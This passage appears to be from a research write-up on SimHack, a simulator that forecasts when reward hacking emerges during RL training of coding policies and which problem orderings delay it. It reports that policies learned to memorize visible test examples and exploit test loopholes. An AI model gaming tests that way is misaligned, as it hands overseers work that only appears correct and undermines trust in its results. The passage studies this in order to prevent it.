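The forecasts were accurate enough to improve training. The researchers used the simulator to choose four orderings of the problems, and in real runs these delayed the onset of hacking by an average of 96.6% compared with four standard orderings. Starting with easy problems, a common practice, led to earlier hacking than many of the alternatives. This may be because it leaves the hard problems grouped at the end, when few correct solutions compete with the hacks.

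The simulator also identified which early behaviors were likely to spread. In the tasks where policies could memorize examples, most of the starting policy's faulty programs that passed the visible examples were ordinary wrong solutions. Clear memorization was much rarer, but it eventually dominated training. An auditor who ranked the problems in the starting policy's code by frequency would have put memorization near the bottom.

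SimHack would be harder to apply to a learned reward model, because it needs a detector that can tell whether each response contains a hack. A developer can write that detector in advance for a known loophole in a programming test, but if a reward model overrates some unknown style of writing, the developer would first have to discover what the policy will exploit.
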